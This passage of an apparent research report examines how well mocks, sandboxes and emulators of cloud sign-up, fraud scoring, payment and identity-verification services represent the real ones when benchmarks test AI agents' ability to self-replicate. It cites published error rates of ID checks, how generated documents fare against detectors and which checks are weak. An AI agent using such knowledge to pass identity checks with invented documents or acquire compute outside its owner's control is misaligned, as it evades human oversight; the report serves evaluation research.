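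It's hard to predict how such a system would score an autonomous AI agent, because the model was trained on past customers and few of them were agents acting for themselves. It might flag an agent because the activity looks automated, or accept it because it doesn't resemble earlier fraud. A provider could find out without opening any accounts by running a test agent's sign-up data through its live scoring system and reporting only the decision, but an outside tester can't do this without the provider's help.

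### What the providers' own test modes leave out

A provider's own sandbox is often the most faithful stand-in for the real service's response formats, since the provider has the real software. It may be less faithful in other respects, because sandboxes exist to help developers check their code, and developers need predictable results.

Stripe, a company that processes payments for online businesses, uses a product called Radar to score live payments for fraud. In test mode, Stripe provides special card numbers with fixed results. One number always produces a successful payment, others produce particular kinds of decline, and others produce a payment that Radar treats as high-risk. Because the tester chooses the result by choosing the number, the test shows whether the developer's software handles a blocked payment properly, but not whether Stripe would block a particular customer.

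Stripe's test mode similarly lets developers enter special values that make account verification succeed or fail. A business that wants to accept payments has to give information about itself and its owners, and an agent trying to earn money through Stripe would have to do the same. In test mode, an agent that entered a value for success would pass without having an identity to verify.

Plaid, which connects apps to their customers' bank accounts, has a sandbox with invented customers. Developers log in with published test credentials and can set the account balances and trigger some errors. This is useful for testing a budgeting app, but no real bank takes part, so the sandbox can't show whether a bank would accept the agent as a customer.

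A sandbox can also be stricter than the live service. Stripe has long set lower rate limits in test mode than in live mode, so a program that sends many requests could fail in the sandbox but work in live mode. The rate limits could make an agent's sandbox score too low, and the fixed fraud results could make it too high.

AWS's dry run covers even less of the process, because it only checks an existing customer's permissions. It doesn't check quota or available hardware, so a request that passes could still fail to start a server. AWS's sign-up instructions don't mention a test mode for registration.

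Providers have good reasons for these omissions. A test transaction has no real card, customer or history for a fraud model to assess, and a sandbox that returned real scores would let anyone practise evading the fraud system. Sandboxes will probably continue to leave out the provider's judgement, even if they improve in other ways.

The table compares a basic mock with these sandboxes and the live services. The basic mock is hypothetical because AISI hasn't published the details of its own. For cloud services, the live column follows AWS's documentation.

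| Obstacle | Basic mock | Provider sandbox | Live service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and phone codes | Codes always arrive | Unknown for cloud sign-up | Failed phone checks can lead to a support case |
| Payment card | Accepts any well-formed number | Result fixed by the test card number | Card's bank answers an authorisation request |
| Fraud score | None | Tester chooses the result | Based on signals; refusal rate unknown |
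| Account activation | Immediate | Unknown for cloud; tester chooses the result for payments | Minutes to 24 hours, sometimes longer; share reviewed by staff unknown |
| GPU quota | None | Unknown whether the dry run checks it | Zero by default in the published European list; approval rate unknown |
| Rate limits | None | Unknown for the cloud dry run; lower than live for payments | Separate limits for each account and region |
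| Hardware shortage | None | Unknown for the dry run | Request fails; frequency unknown |
| Interface drift | Stays as built | Unknown | Pages change, sometimes for only some customers at first |

A carefully built emulator could supply many of the details missing from the mock column, including quotas, rate limits and waiting times. The refusal rates in the last column are harder to reproduce. A tester could try several plausible rates and report how much the agent's score changes. This would show whether the conclusion depends on the refusal rate, though not what the true rate is.

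### Changing pages and approved routes for agents

In its weekly news of 24 August 2026, AWS (2026) announced that it was gradually introducing new sign-in and sign-up pages. It advised organisations that use browser automation or scripts on the sign-in page to check how the changes might affect them. A script that looks for a particular button can stop working when the page changes. A language-model agent may cope better because it reads the page again each time, but testers can't check this with a simulated page built in 2025.

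AWS is introducing the changes gradually, so two customers signing up on the same day may see different pages. A tester who compares a mock with the live site only once, from a single account, could miss a version that other customers are already using.

AWS is also making it easier for customers to use agents openly. AWS's *Compare sign-up options* lists a script that connects an agent on the customer's own computer to their AWS accounts. Only customers who use the newer sign-up process can get the script, and they can also set a monthly spending limit on paid accounts. In the examples AWS describes, a customer opens the account before letting the agent use it, so AWS can still hold the customer responsible.

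Agents can also make payments through an approved service. In August 2026, AWS made payments generally available in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. Customers can set up payment credentials from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, in the AWS console. The service supports the Machine Payment Protocol and x402, two sets of rules for payments by software.

x402 is named after 402, the web's status code for "payment required". An agent asks a seller's server for something, such as data. The server replies with code 402 and a price. The agent's software sends the request again with a payment attached, and the server delivers the data. AWS also supports a version called "upto" for purchases whose price isn't known in advance, such as the use of an AI model. The buyer approves a maximum, and the seller charges for what the buyer uses.

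These routes remove some obstacles for authorised agents. An agent working in its owner's account doesn't have to register, receive a phone code or add a card. It may also inherit a quota the owner has built up. By default, AWS gives any application or code in one of the new projects access to everything else in that project. The remaining obstacles include the quota, any spending limit and the owner's attention.

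An agent acting without permission inside a customer's account could misuse access that the customer gave it, and sign-up checks would not stop it. If it had no account, it would still have to become a customer. Approved routes for agents might make things harder for it, if providers begin to treat undeclared automation as more suspicious once honest agents have another option.

Direct payments could weaken the sign-up barrier in another way. Under x402, a seller can provide a paid service without first opening an account for the buyer. If sellers offered GPU servers on these terms, a simulation of those purchases with no account review could be fairly realistic. The services mentioned in AWS's announcement are pay-per-use ones such as AI inference, which lets a buyer use a model that someone else runs. A replicating agent needs a machine where it can install its own weights, and the announcement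 doesn't mention any sellers offering such machines.

Tests should record whether the agent starts with no account, a new account that a person has opened for it, or access to an established customer's account. AWS treats these cases differently, and an agent that could do little without an account might get a GPU server within minutes through an established customer's account.

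## Identity checks in tests and in operation

An agent that starts without an account may have to prove who it is before a company will serve it. The evidence about these checks is better than the evidence about cloud sign-up, because US government agencies have measured how often commercial products accept and reject people. A tester can compare a simulated know-your-customer (KYC) check with those measurements.

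### The stages of a remote check

Companies build remote identity checks from several stages and combine them in different ways. *Zero-to-One IDV* (Vaidya and Awasthi, 2025) describes the usual parts in a conceptual model that contains no measurements.

The customer first photographs an identity document, usually with a phone, and software rejects images that are too dark or blurred. The software then checks for signs that the document is genuine by reading the text, comparing the layout with known examples, testing whether the fields agree, and looking for security features such as holograms.

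Next, the customer takes a selfie, and a face matcher calculates how similar it is to the photograph on the document. The company also runs a liveness check on the selfie. Active checks ask the customer to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Passive checks analyse an image or video without asking the customer to do anything more.

The remaining stages use evidence other than the pictures. The company may look up the customer's details in other records, such as a credit bureau's, and compare the name with sanctions lists. It may also assess the device, the network connection and the number of recent attempts. It then accepts the customer, refuses them or passes the case to staff. After acceptance, it can keep monitoring the account, and unusual payments may lead to another check months later.

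RepliBench's identity task requires a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented document. In April 2025, every model tested failed it. The table shows how much of each stage a task like this can represent.

| Stage | What two uploaded images can represent |
|---|---|
| Document capture | Image quality, but not the act of photographing a physical card |
| Document authentication | Layout and agreement between fields, but little about the card's materials |
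| Face match | All of it |
| Liveness check | A passive check of a still image, but not an active check |
| Database lookup | Nothing, unless the tester also builds a set of records |
| Device and session risk | Nothing |
| Manual review | Most of it, if a person looks at the images |
| Later monitoring | Nothing |

The lookup matters a lot when the person is invented, because even a flawless picture of a document doesn't create a credit history. How much it protects a company depends on which records the company checks.

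### How often commercial products reject honest people

The General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, tested five commercial remote identity-verification products on people using their own phones in their own surroundings. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 participants. Each person photographed their identity card and face for each of the five products, in random order. Every participant was genuine, so the researchers counted any rejection as an error, whichever stage caused it.

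Four products rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of these people, and the fifth rejected 53.1%. One of the four also rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than participants overall, by a margin too large to attribute to chance.

These rates could be too high or too low. The results exclude people who gave up partway through, which probably makes the checks look easier than they were. But participants never learned whether they had failed, so they couldn't try again as a real customer might. Nobody in the study was trying to cheat, so the results don't show how many fraudulent applicants the products would accept.

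Lighting and phones explain some of the rejections. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive liveness checks on 634 paid volunteers with three models of phone. The vendors had set their products to reject about 1% of genuine users. Howard and colleagues looked at each product's worst result across the three phones and asked whether it stayed below 3%:

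- In office lighting with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine products did.
- When an app took the pictures automatically and nobody helped, four did.
- In near darkness, one did.

The phone could affect rejection rates as much as the lighting. In near darkness, one product rejected 66% of people on one phone and 4% on another, although it rejected almost nobody on either phone in office lighting.

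An agent that uploads a clean, generated selfie to a simulated check has none of these problems. A mock that accepts every pair of images that look right is therefore easier for an agent to pass than real products are for honest customers.

### Errors in both directions

A full assessment of a product needs two error rates. The FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), an industry specification, defines the false accept rate for documents as the proportion of checks on fraudulent documents that wrongly confirm them as genuine. The false reject rate is the proportion of checks on genuine documents that wrongly reject them.

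The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) measured both in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, a test of commercial products at a facility in Maryland. The document part used genuine IDs, counterfeit IDs and smartphone images (Singal, 2026, *Inside DHS's RIVR*). DHS set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each error rate, and it published the results without the vendors' names.

Document checking was the weakest part for honest users. Only one of the seven participating products met the minimum standard for both accepting genuine documents and rejecting fraudulent ones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones.

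Two of the better-performing vendors have since identified themselves, and Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* gives their error rates. Incode's product rejected 0.6% of genuine documents and accepted 13.79% of fraudulent ones, while Microblink's rejected 3.15% and accepted 0.88%.

Face matching went much better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the test covered 16 vendors, 1,632 volunteers and three phone models. Paravision had the lowest false match rate, wrongly matching 26 pairs in nearly 8 million comparisons between different people. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the 16 products met all the minimum standards and five met all the goals, but three failed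 to match more than half of genuine people to their own documents. The median product made about 11 times as many false matches when the two people were demographically similar.

Liveness products also varied widely. In the 2025 test, one active check accepted no attacks but rejected 6% of genuine users. An earlier round of DHS tests had a wider spread. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the active products in that round accepted between 41% and 94% of genuine users. On one group of attacks, the median product had an error rate of 2% and the worst had one of 88%.

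DHS presented the combined results of the 2025 test in a webinar on 30 September 2026, which Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* summarises:

| Stage | Genuine users accepted (median product) | Fraud detected |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | 79% | 87% of fraudulent documents (median) |
| Face match | 99% | 99.99% of impostors |
| Liveness check | 96% | 53% (median), for the most successful type of attack only |

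If the stages are independent, a genuine user who uses the median product at each one passes all three about 75% of the time (0.79 × 0.99 × 0.96). This fits DHS's estimate that about one in four legitimate users failed to complete the process.

The earlier DHS tests produced a more pessimistic figure. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that DHS evaluated 3,024 combinations of document, face and liveness products. The median combination accepted 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC's staff work on the DHS tests, and the company sells testing services, so it has an interest in stressing how much products differ. The 46% also isn't an estimate of what customers experience, because companies would presumably avoid the worst combinations.

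All these DHS tests are themselves simulations of opening an account. They measure the document and face checks but leave out the database lookup, device assessment and later monitoring, so a product accepting 14% of counterfeit documents doesn't mean that 14% of counterfeiters get a bank account.

### Why one fixed threshold can't represent the market

The rates for Incode and Microblink show how the two kinds of error interact with manual review. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a company and 100 of them present fraudulent documents. Staff review every document the software rejects, and they approve 90% of the genuine ones and, by mistake, 5% of the fraudulent ones. The software's error rates come from the DHS test, and the other numbers are invented.

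| | With Incode's rates | With Microblink's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine documents the software rejects | 59 | 312 |
| Fraudulent documents the software accepts | 14 | 1 |
| Cases for staff to review | 146 | 411 |
| Genuine applicants refused after review | 6 | 31 |
| Fraudulent applicants accepted after review | 18 | 6 |

Reviewers accept most of the honest applicants whom the software rejected, but also some of the fraudulent ones. At Microblink's rates, manual review raises the number of fraudulent applicants accepted from 1 to 6, so most of the fraud that gets through is due to staff mistakes. A company using the product that rejected more than 97% of genuine documents would have to review nearly all its applicants by hand, so the result would depend almost entirely on the reviewers.

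Many identity checks score each submission and apply a threshold, as fraud scoring does. A mock can copy this with one scoring rule and one threshold, but then it represents only one product at one setting. Products also differ in how well their scores separate genuine documents from fraudulent ones. The product with the 97% rejection rate can't match Microblink's product by changing its threshold, because a less strict threshold would let in more than the 10% of fraudulent documents it already accepted.

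A benchmark result such as AISI's count of task families with a pass@10 above 50% can depend on which product the tester imitates. If an agent's documents fooled a product as often as the counterfeits in the DHS test did, and its ten attempts were independent, its pass@10 would be about 77% at Incode's rate and 8% at Microblink's. The real numbers would be different, since AI agents didn't make the counterfeits in the test and ten attempts with similar images are unlikely to be independent.

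A tester also has to decide how to score an image that the software can't process. In its next round of document tests, DHS will treat such a failure as suspicious, so it will count as a false rejection if the document is genuine and as a detection if it is fraudulent. A real company might ask for another photograph, which would help honest customers but also give fraudulent ones another chance. A mock that rejects unreadable images outright could be stricter than that company.

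The published rates at least give realistic values to a tester who tries a mock with several different refusal rates.

### What generated documents look like, and what they lack

AISI predicted in 2025 that scores on its identity task would rise substantially as image generators improved. Research from 2026 supports this prediction for the documents' appearance, but findings are mixed on whether real checks would accept them.

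For *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) produced images with several publicly available models and examined them by hand as a document specialist would. The images resembled documents on the surface but lacked the structure and forensic detail of real ones. Vinogradov points out that a real document's materials and printing methods leave characteristic textures, and that some of its inks have a granular, glittering look that a digital picture of the overall pattern doesn't reproduce.

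The study is qualitative, has a single author and uses selected examples. Vinogradov didn't submit the images to any commercial product. The results suggest that a specialist can recognise such documents, but an automated check working from a compressed phone photograph may not have enough detail to do the same.

Public collections of document images consist mostly of printed templates or purely digital designs, because real documents contain personal data. Vinogradov argues that these collections capture design and layout but under-represent the physical features that make a document hard to copy. A simulated KYC check trained on them will rely mainly on layout, which is the part that image generators imitate best. The check would probably be too lenient, and would become more lenient as the generators improved.

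Other evidence suggests that automated detection also has serious limits. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) surveyed 53 publications on forged identity documents and tested detection models on synthetic ID cards that were new to them. Even the strongest publicly available models accepted more than 25% of the fake cards at settings chosen to favour security. Commercial vendors have private data and may do better. The paper also lists public reports of AI-generated documents passing automated KYC checks, and notes that some give more evidence than others.

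Vinogradov agrees with Das and colleagues more than their conclusions suggest, because a document can lack forensic authenticity and still pass a check that doesn't test for it.

Better measurements may come soon, because DHS is extending its tests to AI-generated documents and deepfakes (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). The test on generated document images is voluntary for document-checking vendors, so its results may come mainly from companies that expect to do well.

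Researchers have also started to measure whether synthetic documents are a fair substitute for real ones in tests. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IDSPACE*, built a generator that adjusts details such as fonts, noise and brightness. It does this so that, as closely as possible, the synthetic document looks like an original with the same personal details and a fraud detector reaches the same verdict on both. They report that their method improved the consistency of verdicts by 15–45% over earlier methods, using only a few original samples.

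This definition of fidelity is useful for identity checks because it covers the decision as well as the appearance. But the originals used for comparison include documents from MIDV-2020, a public collection. According to Vinogradov, the MIDV collections consist of templates that researchers printed and laminated, so a mock that matches them may not match government-issued documents.

### What identity vendors' sandboxes return

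Sandboxes for identity checks can fix the outcome in advance, much as the payment sandboxes do. Onfido, for example, has documented a sandbox that returns prepared results without analysing the uploaded images.

The quality of an agent's images does not affect the result in a sandbox of this kind. RepliBench's simple KYC system presumably examined the images in some way, since AISI expected better image generation to raise the scores. In that respect it was probably closer to a live service than a vendor's sandbox would have been.

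The GSA and DHS tests show that outsiders can get real decisions from commercial products without opening accounts. The GSA sent participants' images to the vendors' products and required the vendors to delete all the data within 24 hours. DHS tests products on images the vendors have never seen. An AI evaluator could make a similar agreement with a vendor, submit an agent's documents and learn whether the product would have accepted them. This would replace the most uncertain part of the simulation with a real product, though the result would cover only the stages the vendor provides.

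### Banks and cloud providers

Under the Customer Identification Program rule, US banks must collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. They must also verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time, using methods suited to the risk.

The rule doesn't require a selfie or a liveness check. A bank can verify a customer with documents, with other methods such as comparing their details with a credit bureau's records, or with both. Better image generation won't help an agent at a bank that relies on records alone. RepliBench's identity task represents one common kind of check rather than the legal minimum.

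Cloud providers in the US have had no equivalent general duty, so each decides what to ask customers for. AWS's published sign-up steps don't routinely require an identity document.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required US providers of cloud infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers, bringing their identity checks closer to those of banks. Providers would first have had to find out which customers were foreign, so the rule would have affected sign-up for Americans too. The department had not finalized the rule when the administration changed in January 2025. Anyone designing a test around the proposal would need to check its current status.

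This difference affects what counts as an accurate simulation. A simulated bank that opens accounts without identifying anyone is too lenient. A simulated cloud provider that does the same may be accurate for many customers, and one that demands a passport from everybody may be too strict. But a cloud provider that asks for a payment card relies partly on the card issuer's identity check. An agent trying to open a cloud account with a card in its own name would usually face a bank's identity check first.

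## Sending the same requests to emulators and real services

The US government tests of identity products compared each product's verdicts with known answers. For a cloud service, the right answer is whatever the live service does, so researchers check emulators by differential testing, which means sending the same requests to both and comparing the responses. This works well for storage and databases, and the results give some idea of how far to trust emulators of other services.

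### How the comparison works

In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, Mazhar, Alam and colleagues (2025) compared two widely used emulators with the services they copy. Azurite is Microsoft's emulator of Azure Storage, and LocalStack is an independent company's emulator of AWS. The study covered Azure's Blob service (files), Queue service (messages) and Table service (simple records), and AWS's S3 (files) and DynamoDB (a database). These five services offer 255 operations, which the paper calls APIs, such as creating a container or deleting a file.

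A program called a fuzzer generated most of the requests. It started with ordinary values and changed them using the rules in the provider's published specification. It also worked out which operations depend on others, so it created a file before trying to delete one. After each request, the software compared the status codes and any error codes and messages from the emulator and the real service. It also checked the stored data, for example by counting the files.

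Seven mismatches appeared only in the stored data, so comparing replies alone would have missed them. For example, when the fuzzer sent a request to restore a deleted container (a kind of folder), both Azure and Azurite reported success, but Azure brought back the old container while Azurite created a new, empty one.

The fuzzer sent its requests through SDKs, the software kits that providers give developers. SDKs reject some badly formed requests before sending them. Using them made sense for a study of software testing because most developers use SDKs. But agents sometimes write raw requests with a command-line tool such as curl, as they did in *ClawsBench*, and may run into mismatches between the emulator and the real service that an SDK would have hidden.

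Cost is a weak reason for AI testers to skip this kind of comparison. One software project's tests in the study made more than 120,000 calls to Azure, and running them 500 times cost $74.50, or about 15 cents per run.

### Two mismatches in detail

In total, 94 of the 255 operations (37%) behaved differently on the emulator and the live service. An operation counts as different if the fuzzer found any request or sequence of requests that exposed a difference. Many of these are unusual, so the 37% is not the share of requests that get the wrong reply.

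One common sequence involves deletion. Suppose a program deletes a container on Azure and immediately creates a new one with the same name:

1. Azure answers the deletion request with code 202, which means that it has accepted the request but may not have finished the work.
2. The program asks for a new container with the old name.
3. If the deletion is still running, Azure refuses with code 409, a conflict, and explains that it is still deleting the old container.

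Azurite finishes every deletion before it replies, so it accepts the request for a new container with code 201, "created". A tester who tried the operations one at a time would miss this lenient mismatch, because each reply looks correct by itself. The live result also depends on timing, because a large container takes longer to delete than a small one and a program that waits long enough will succeed. A current agent can probably wait or choose another name easily, so this mismatch alone would raise its score only slightly.

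Missing authorisation checks are more serious. S3's PutBucketAcl operation sets who can access a storage bucket. The live service refuses the request if the caller doesn't show that it has permission, but emulators often skip this check and return code 200 (success). Mazhar and colleagues found this problem in both Azure and AWS operations, and it accounted for 8% of all the mismatches.

An agent that never obtained valid credentials could therefore complete a storage task on such an emulator. The rule the emulator leaves out is simple and usually written plainly in the provider's documentation, while rules about which customers to trust are much harder to copy.

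Emulator makers had certified 37 of the 94 mismatched operations as fully supported. LocalStack uses five kinds of test to certify an operation, and 22 of its 60 mismatched operations had passed all five. An operation listed as "supported" in an emulator's documentation has been tested, but the label is little indication of how the emulator handles unusual requests.

### Strict in the catalogue, lenient in use

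Mazhar and colleagues found 98 mismatches in the 94 operations and sorted them by their effect on a developer's tests. Of the mismatches, 35 were lenient, 45 were strict and 18 made debugging harder.

In one strict mismatch, LocalStack misapplied S3's rules about regions and refused a valid request that S3 accepted. In the debugging cases the paper describes, both services refuse the request but return different errors. For example, when a program tries to copy a file using an invalid name, S3 returns code 400 and identifies the name as the problem, while LocalStack returns code 500, which normally means the server has failed. A developer or an agent that relies on LocalStack's error may retry a request that can never work.

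Strict mismatches, which can lead to underestimating an agent, are more common by this count than lenient ones, which can lead to overestimating it. The study also ran the existing test suites of ten open-source projects on both the emulators and the live services, and there the mismatches were mostly lenient. Of the 100 tests that gave different results, 96 passed on the emulator and failed on the live service.

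One project, DurableTask, produced 79 of those 96. Without it, most differences were still lenient (17 of 21, or 81%), but those 21 came from only four projects, and the other five projects had none. The 96% is therefore a poor estimate for software in general.

The way developers work probably explains much of the contrast, although the study didn't test this. Nine of the ten projects run their automatic tests on emulators. A strict mismatch makes a test fail, so a developer notices and changes the test, avoids the feature or reports the bug. Nobody has a reason to investigate a lenient mismatch, because the test still passes, so lenient mismatches stay in the test suite while the strict ones gradually disappear.

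Popularity may also be a factor, because many strict mismatches come from features the emulator lacks, and emulator makers tend to build popular features first. The fuzzer tried all 105 operations in Azure's three storage services, but the projects' tests used only 43 of them, 12 of which had a mismatch.

The same filtering probably happens when researchers build a benchmark for agents. They check that each task can be solved in the simulation, and every *ClawsBench* task comes with a reference solution. The builders will find and fix a strict mismatch that blocks this solution, but they can miss a lenient one because the solution still works. A carefully prepared benchmark may therefore contain mostly lenient mismatches along the expected route, though an agent that tries an unusual route could still run into a missing feature. This is a guess for RepliBench, where no study has measured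 the balance.

### Where the mismatches come from

Mazhar and colleagues traced each mismatch to one of three causes. The totals in this table are sums of the figures for each service.

| Service | Operations that differed | Incomplete specification | Unspecified behaviour | Implementation defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Blob | 31 of 72 | 18 | 1 | 12 |
| Azure Queue | 2 of 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
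| Azure Table | 1 of 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AWS S3 | 33 of 97 | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| AWS DynamoDB | 27 of 53 | 2 | 4 | 21 |
| Total | 94 of 255 | 32 | 21 | 45 |

Emulator makers generate part of their code from machine-readable specifications published by cloud providers, so the generated code doesn't check rules that the specifications omit. The Azure Blob specification gives data types or other limits for only 63 of its 107 parameters. It omits, for example, the required format for the identifier of a lease, which is a temporary lock on a file. Azure rejects identifiers in any other format, but the emulator Azurite accepts any text. The missing authorisation checks have the same cause, because providers usually state authorisation requirements only in text written for people.

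Unspecified behaviour is behaviour that the specification language doesn't address, such as whether a deletion finishes before the reply arrives, or what happens when a customer asks for something that doesn't exist. If a customer requests a storage setting that nobody has created, S3 returns code 404, "not found", while LocalStack reports success and returns an empty setting. Eleven of the S3 mismatches were of this kind.

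Implementation defects are either missing features or ordinary bugs. Missing features caused 74% of the DynamoDB mismatches. When the paper appeared, developers had confirmed six of the ten emulator bugs and fixed five.

Two of the bugs were in the live cloud services. In one, the fuzzer requested a lease much longer than the documented range of 15 to 60 seconds allows. Azure failed with an internal error, while Azurite correctly rejected the value. An emulator built perfectly from the documentation would likewise differ from the live service here.

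A tester can reduce these problems without fixing the emulator. Mazhar and colleagues built a tool that runs each test on the emulator, then repeats it on the live service if the test uses an operation known to behave differently there. The tool can also record sequences of requests that have already matched and skip the live run when they recur. The combined method removed every call to the live service for one project but none for DurableTask.

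Remembering sequences of requests would help less with agents, which rarely make the same requests in the same order twice. In a project whose request order varied between runs, this part of the method saved only 0.4% of the calls. But a tester who wants to check a surprising success could replay that one run against the live service. With a storage service, this would cost little and do little harm.

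### Keeping up with a changing service

These comparisons used fixed versions of the emulators and services, so they don't measure interface drift. Other evidence suggests drift can be large. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that 55.6% of the APIs in ToolBench, a large older benchmark of tool use, are no longer available.

Cloud providers rarely remove so much, but they add and change things constantly. Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators*, describe how hard it is to keep an emulator up to date by hand. More than 800 people have contributed to LocalStack over ten years, but it covers 95 of over 240 AWS services, most of them only in part. Moto, the software underlying LocalStack, implements about 32% of the operations the researchers counted in four AWS services (236 of 731).

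Moto covers 177 of the 571 operations (31%) in EC2, which a replicating agent would need. The missing operations are probably a smaller problem for an agent test than that percentage suggests, because renting a server takes only a few common operations. Errors in the covered operations may matter more. For example, Moto lets a customer delete a private network that still has an internet gateway attached, while AWS refuses with the error DependencyViolation.

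LocalStack's developers track some of the drift with a program that checks every week whether AWS has changed its published specifications. The program catches a new parameter or a renamed field, but it would miss a change in a rule that was never in the specifications, such as AWS deleting things more slowly or refusing more new customers.

Bhatnagar and colleagues propose using a language model to write the emulator from the provider's current documentation. The model describes each resource, such as a server or a network address, as a state machine, which lists the facts to remember about the resource and the operations that can change them. For a public internet address, the facts include its region and the network card it is attached to. The rules require the address and the card to be in the same region, and prevent a customer from deleting an address while it is attached.

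The model has to write these descriptions in a small, restricted language with commands for reading a fact, changing it, checking a condition and triggering an operation on another resource. A separate program checks them for obvious mistakes, such as an operation that should only read information but also changes it. An interpreter written by engineers then runs the descriptions as an emulator.

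The next step is a form of differential testing. The software examines the conditions in each state machine and writes short sequences of requests that break exactly one of them, rather than generating requests at random. If the emulator and the real cloud respond differently to a sequence, the language model determines whether its description or the provider's documentation is wrong, and corrects the emulator. To deal with drift, the developers would periodically repeat the process on the latest documentation.

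This was mostly a plan when the paper appeared, and the results come from a small prototype. The emulator built from state machines matched AWS on 11 of 12 test sequences, while one that the same language model wrote directly as ordinary code matched on 3. Twelve sequences are too few for a reliable error rate. The prototype also had all 45 operations of a firewall service for which Moto has 5, but an emulator can include an operation and still get it wrong, as the certified mismatches in LocalStack show.

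The approach depends on good documentation or access to the real service. Any behaviour the documentation omits has to be found by comparing the emulator with the real service, and Bhatnagar and colleagues don't claim that the comparison will find everything.

Faster updates also wouldn't add parts of the service that emulator makers leave out on purpose. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) describes software tested on Moto, an AWS emulator. According to the paper, Moto copies the AWS interfaces but not their delays or rate limits, so the paper's speed measurements don't apply to the real AWS.

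### How agent benchmarks check their stand-ins

Some recent benchmarks for office agents use comparisons like these. For *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues recorded 169 pairs of requests and replies from real Gmail, Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack accounts. They then wrote 328 automatic tests to check that their emulators' replies had the same structure as the real ones. They found the 11 classes of bug and 65 quirks through this work.

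Most of the 11 bug classes concerned the form of a reply. For example, an emulator returned an empty field where the real service left the field out, or returned a complete record where the real service sent only the part that had changed. In at least one class, the emulator's builders had assumed the wrong side effects for an operation. The team fixed all 11 classes before testing any agents, but left two small known differences in place, one of them because no task depended on it.

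The team made or renewed all the recordings between 19 and 27 March 2026, within two weeks of the agent runs, so the services' interfaces had little time to change. Few benchmarks report such dates, which would be useful in any test that copies a commercial service.

The recordings cover only part of what the services do. There are fewer recorded pairs than the 189 operations the emulators implement. A single pair can show a normal reply, but not the many ways the same operation can fail. The checks show that the emulators are closer to the real services than they were before, but Li and colleagues say they can't confirm that simpler stand-ins would have given agents different scores.

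*MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often simulated services correctly accept or refuse requests. The team built the simulators from recorded calls to real apps, such as the workplace app Lark. People wrote valid requests, and a language model altered them to cause errors, for instance by leaving out a required field, using a number outside the allowed range or combining contradictory settings. The team sent both the valid and the altered requests to the real service and recorded the replies. Another language model used the recordings to write a program that imitates the service.

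For comparison, the team had a second simulator built from the documentation alone. It then tested both on 50 recorded requests to Lark, 25 that had succeeded and 25 that had failed. Before each test, the team restored the data Lark had held at the time of the original request, so that a missing contact or calendar wouldn't cause a simulator to fail.

| | Built from documentation | Built from real calls |
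|---|---|---|
| Valid requests accepted | 12 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Valid requests refused (strict) | 13 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| Invalid requests refused | 17 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Invalid requests accepted (lenient) | 8 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Overall agreement | 58% | 94% |

Half of the requests were valid and half invalid, so random guessing would give about 50% agreement, and the simulator built from documentation did only slightly better. It refused about half of the valid requests, often because the language model had invented restrictions that Lark doesn't have. Its error messages were generic, while the other simulator mostly reproduced Lark's own error codes and formats, which are specific enough for an agent to work out what to fix.

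Fifty requests to one app are limited evidence. Allowing for chance, the better simulator's true agreement on similar requests could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. The documentation-only simulator's result also looks very different from the generated AWS emulator's 11 matches out of 12. AWS's documentation is unusually detailed, with more than 4,000 pages on EC2 alone, and the restricted language probably prevented many mistakes. The two tests used different kinds of requests, so we can't tell from them how well simulators based on documentation work in general.

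*ClawsBench* and *MCP-Persona* both started with existing accounts. The researchers recorded what Gmail or Lark does for a logged-in customer, and never had to reproduce the decision to admit that customer.

### Services with no specification to copy

These studies cover storage, databases, cloud infrastructure and office tools, but not sign-up, payment checks, fraud scoring or account review. Providers want customers to know exactly how the services studied behave, because customers write software that depends on them. But providers don't want people to know how fraud scoring works, so they keep its rules secret.

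Mazhar and colleagues count a difference as a mismatch only if it falls within the scope of the service's specification. AWS publishes the steps of its sign-up process and the names of some errors, but no specification covers which applicants it will refuse. An emulator could therefore follow everything AWS has published and still accept or refuse the wrong customers. The simulator built from Lark's documentation made many such errors, even though Lark is an ordinary office app whose maker had no reason to hide the rules.

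Recording real decisions is also much harder for sign-up than for storage. A fuzzer needs to send thousands of requests, many of them deliberately wrong. Asking Azure to lock a file for too long harms nobody, but thousands of false applications would break the provider's terms and waste its reviewers' time. Each application would also affect the next one. Wang and colleagues could restore a Lark account to its earlier state before each comparison, but an outsider can't do that with a provider's records about an applicant.

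The provider could run the comparison itself. Mazhar and colleagues recommend that cloud providers continuously test emulators against their own services, and they heard no confidentiality objections when they discussed describing services' external behavior. Those discussions were about ordinary cloud operations, and a provider might well object if the subject were fraud. It could still keep its rules private and publish only how often a simulated sign-up accepted applicants the real system would have refused, and how often it did the reverse.

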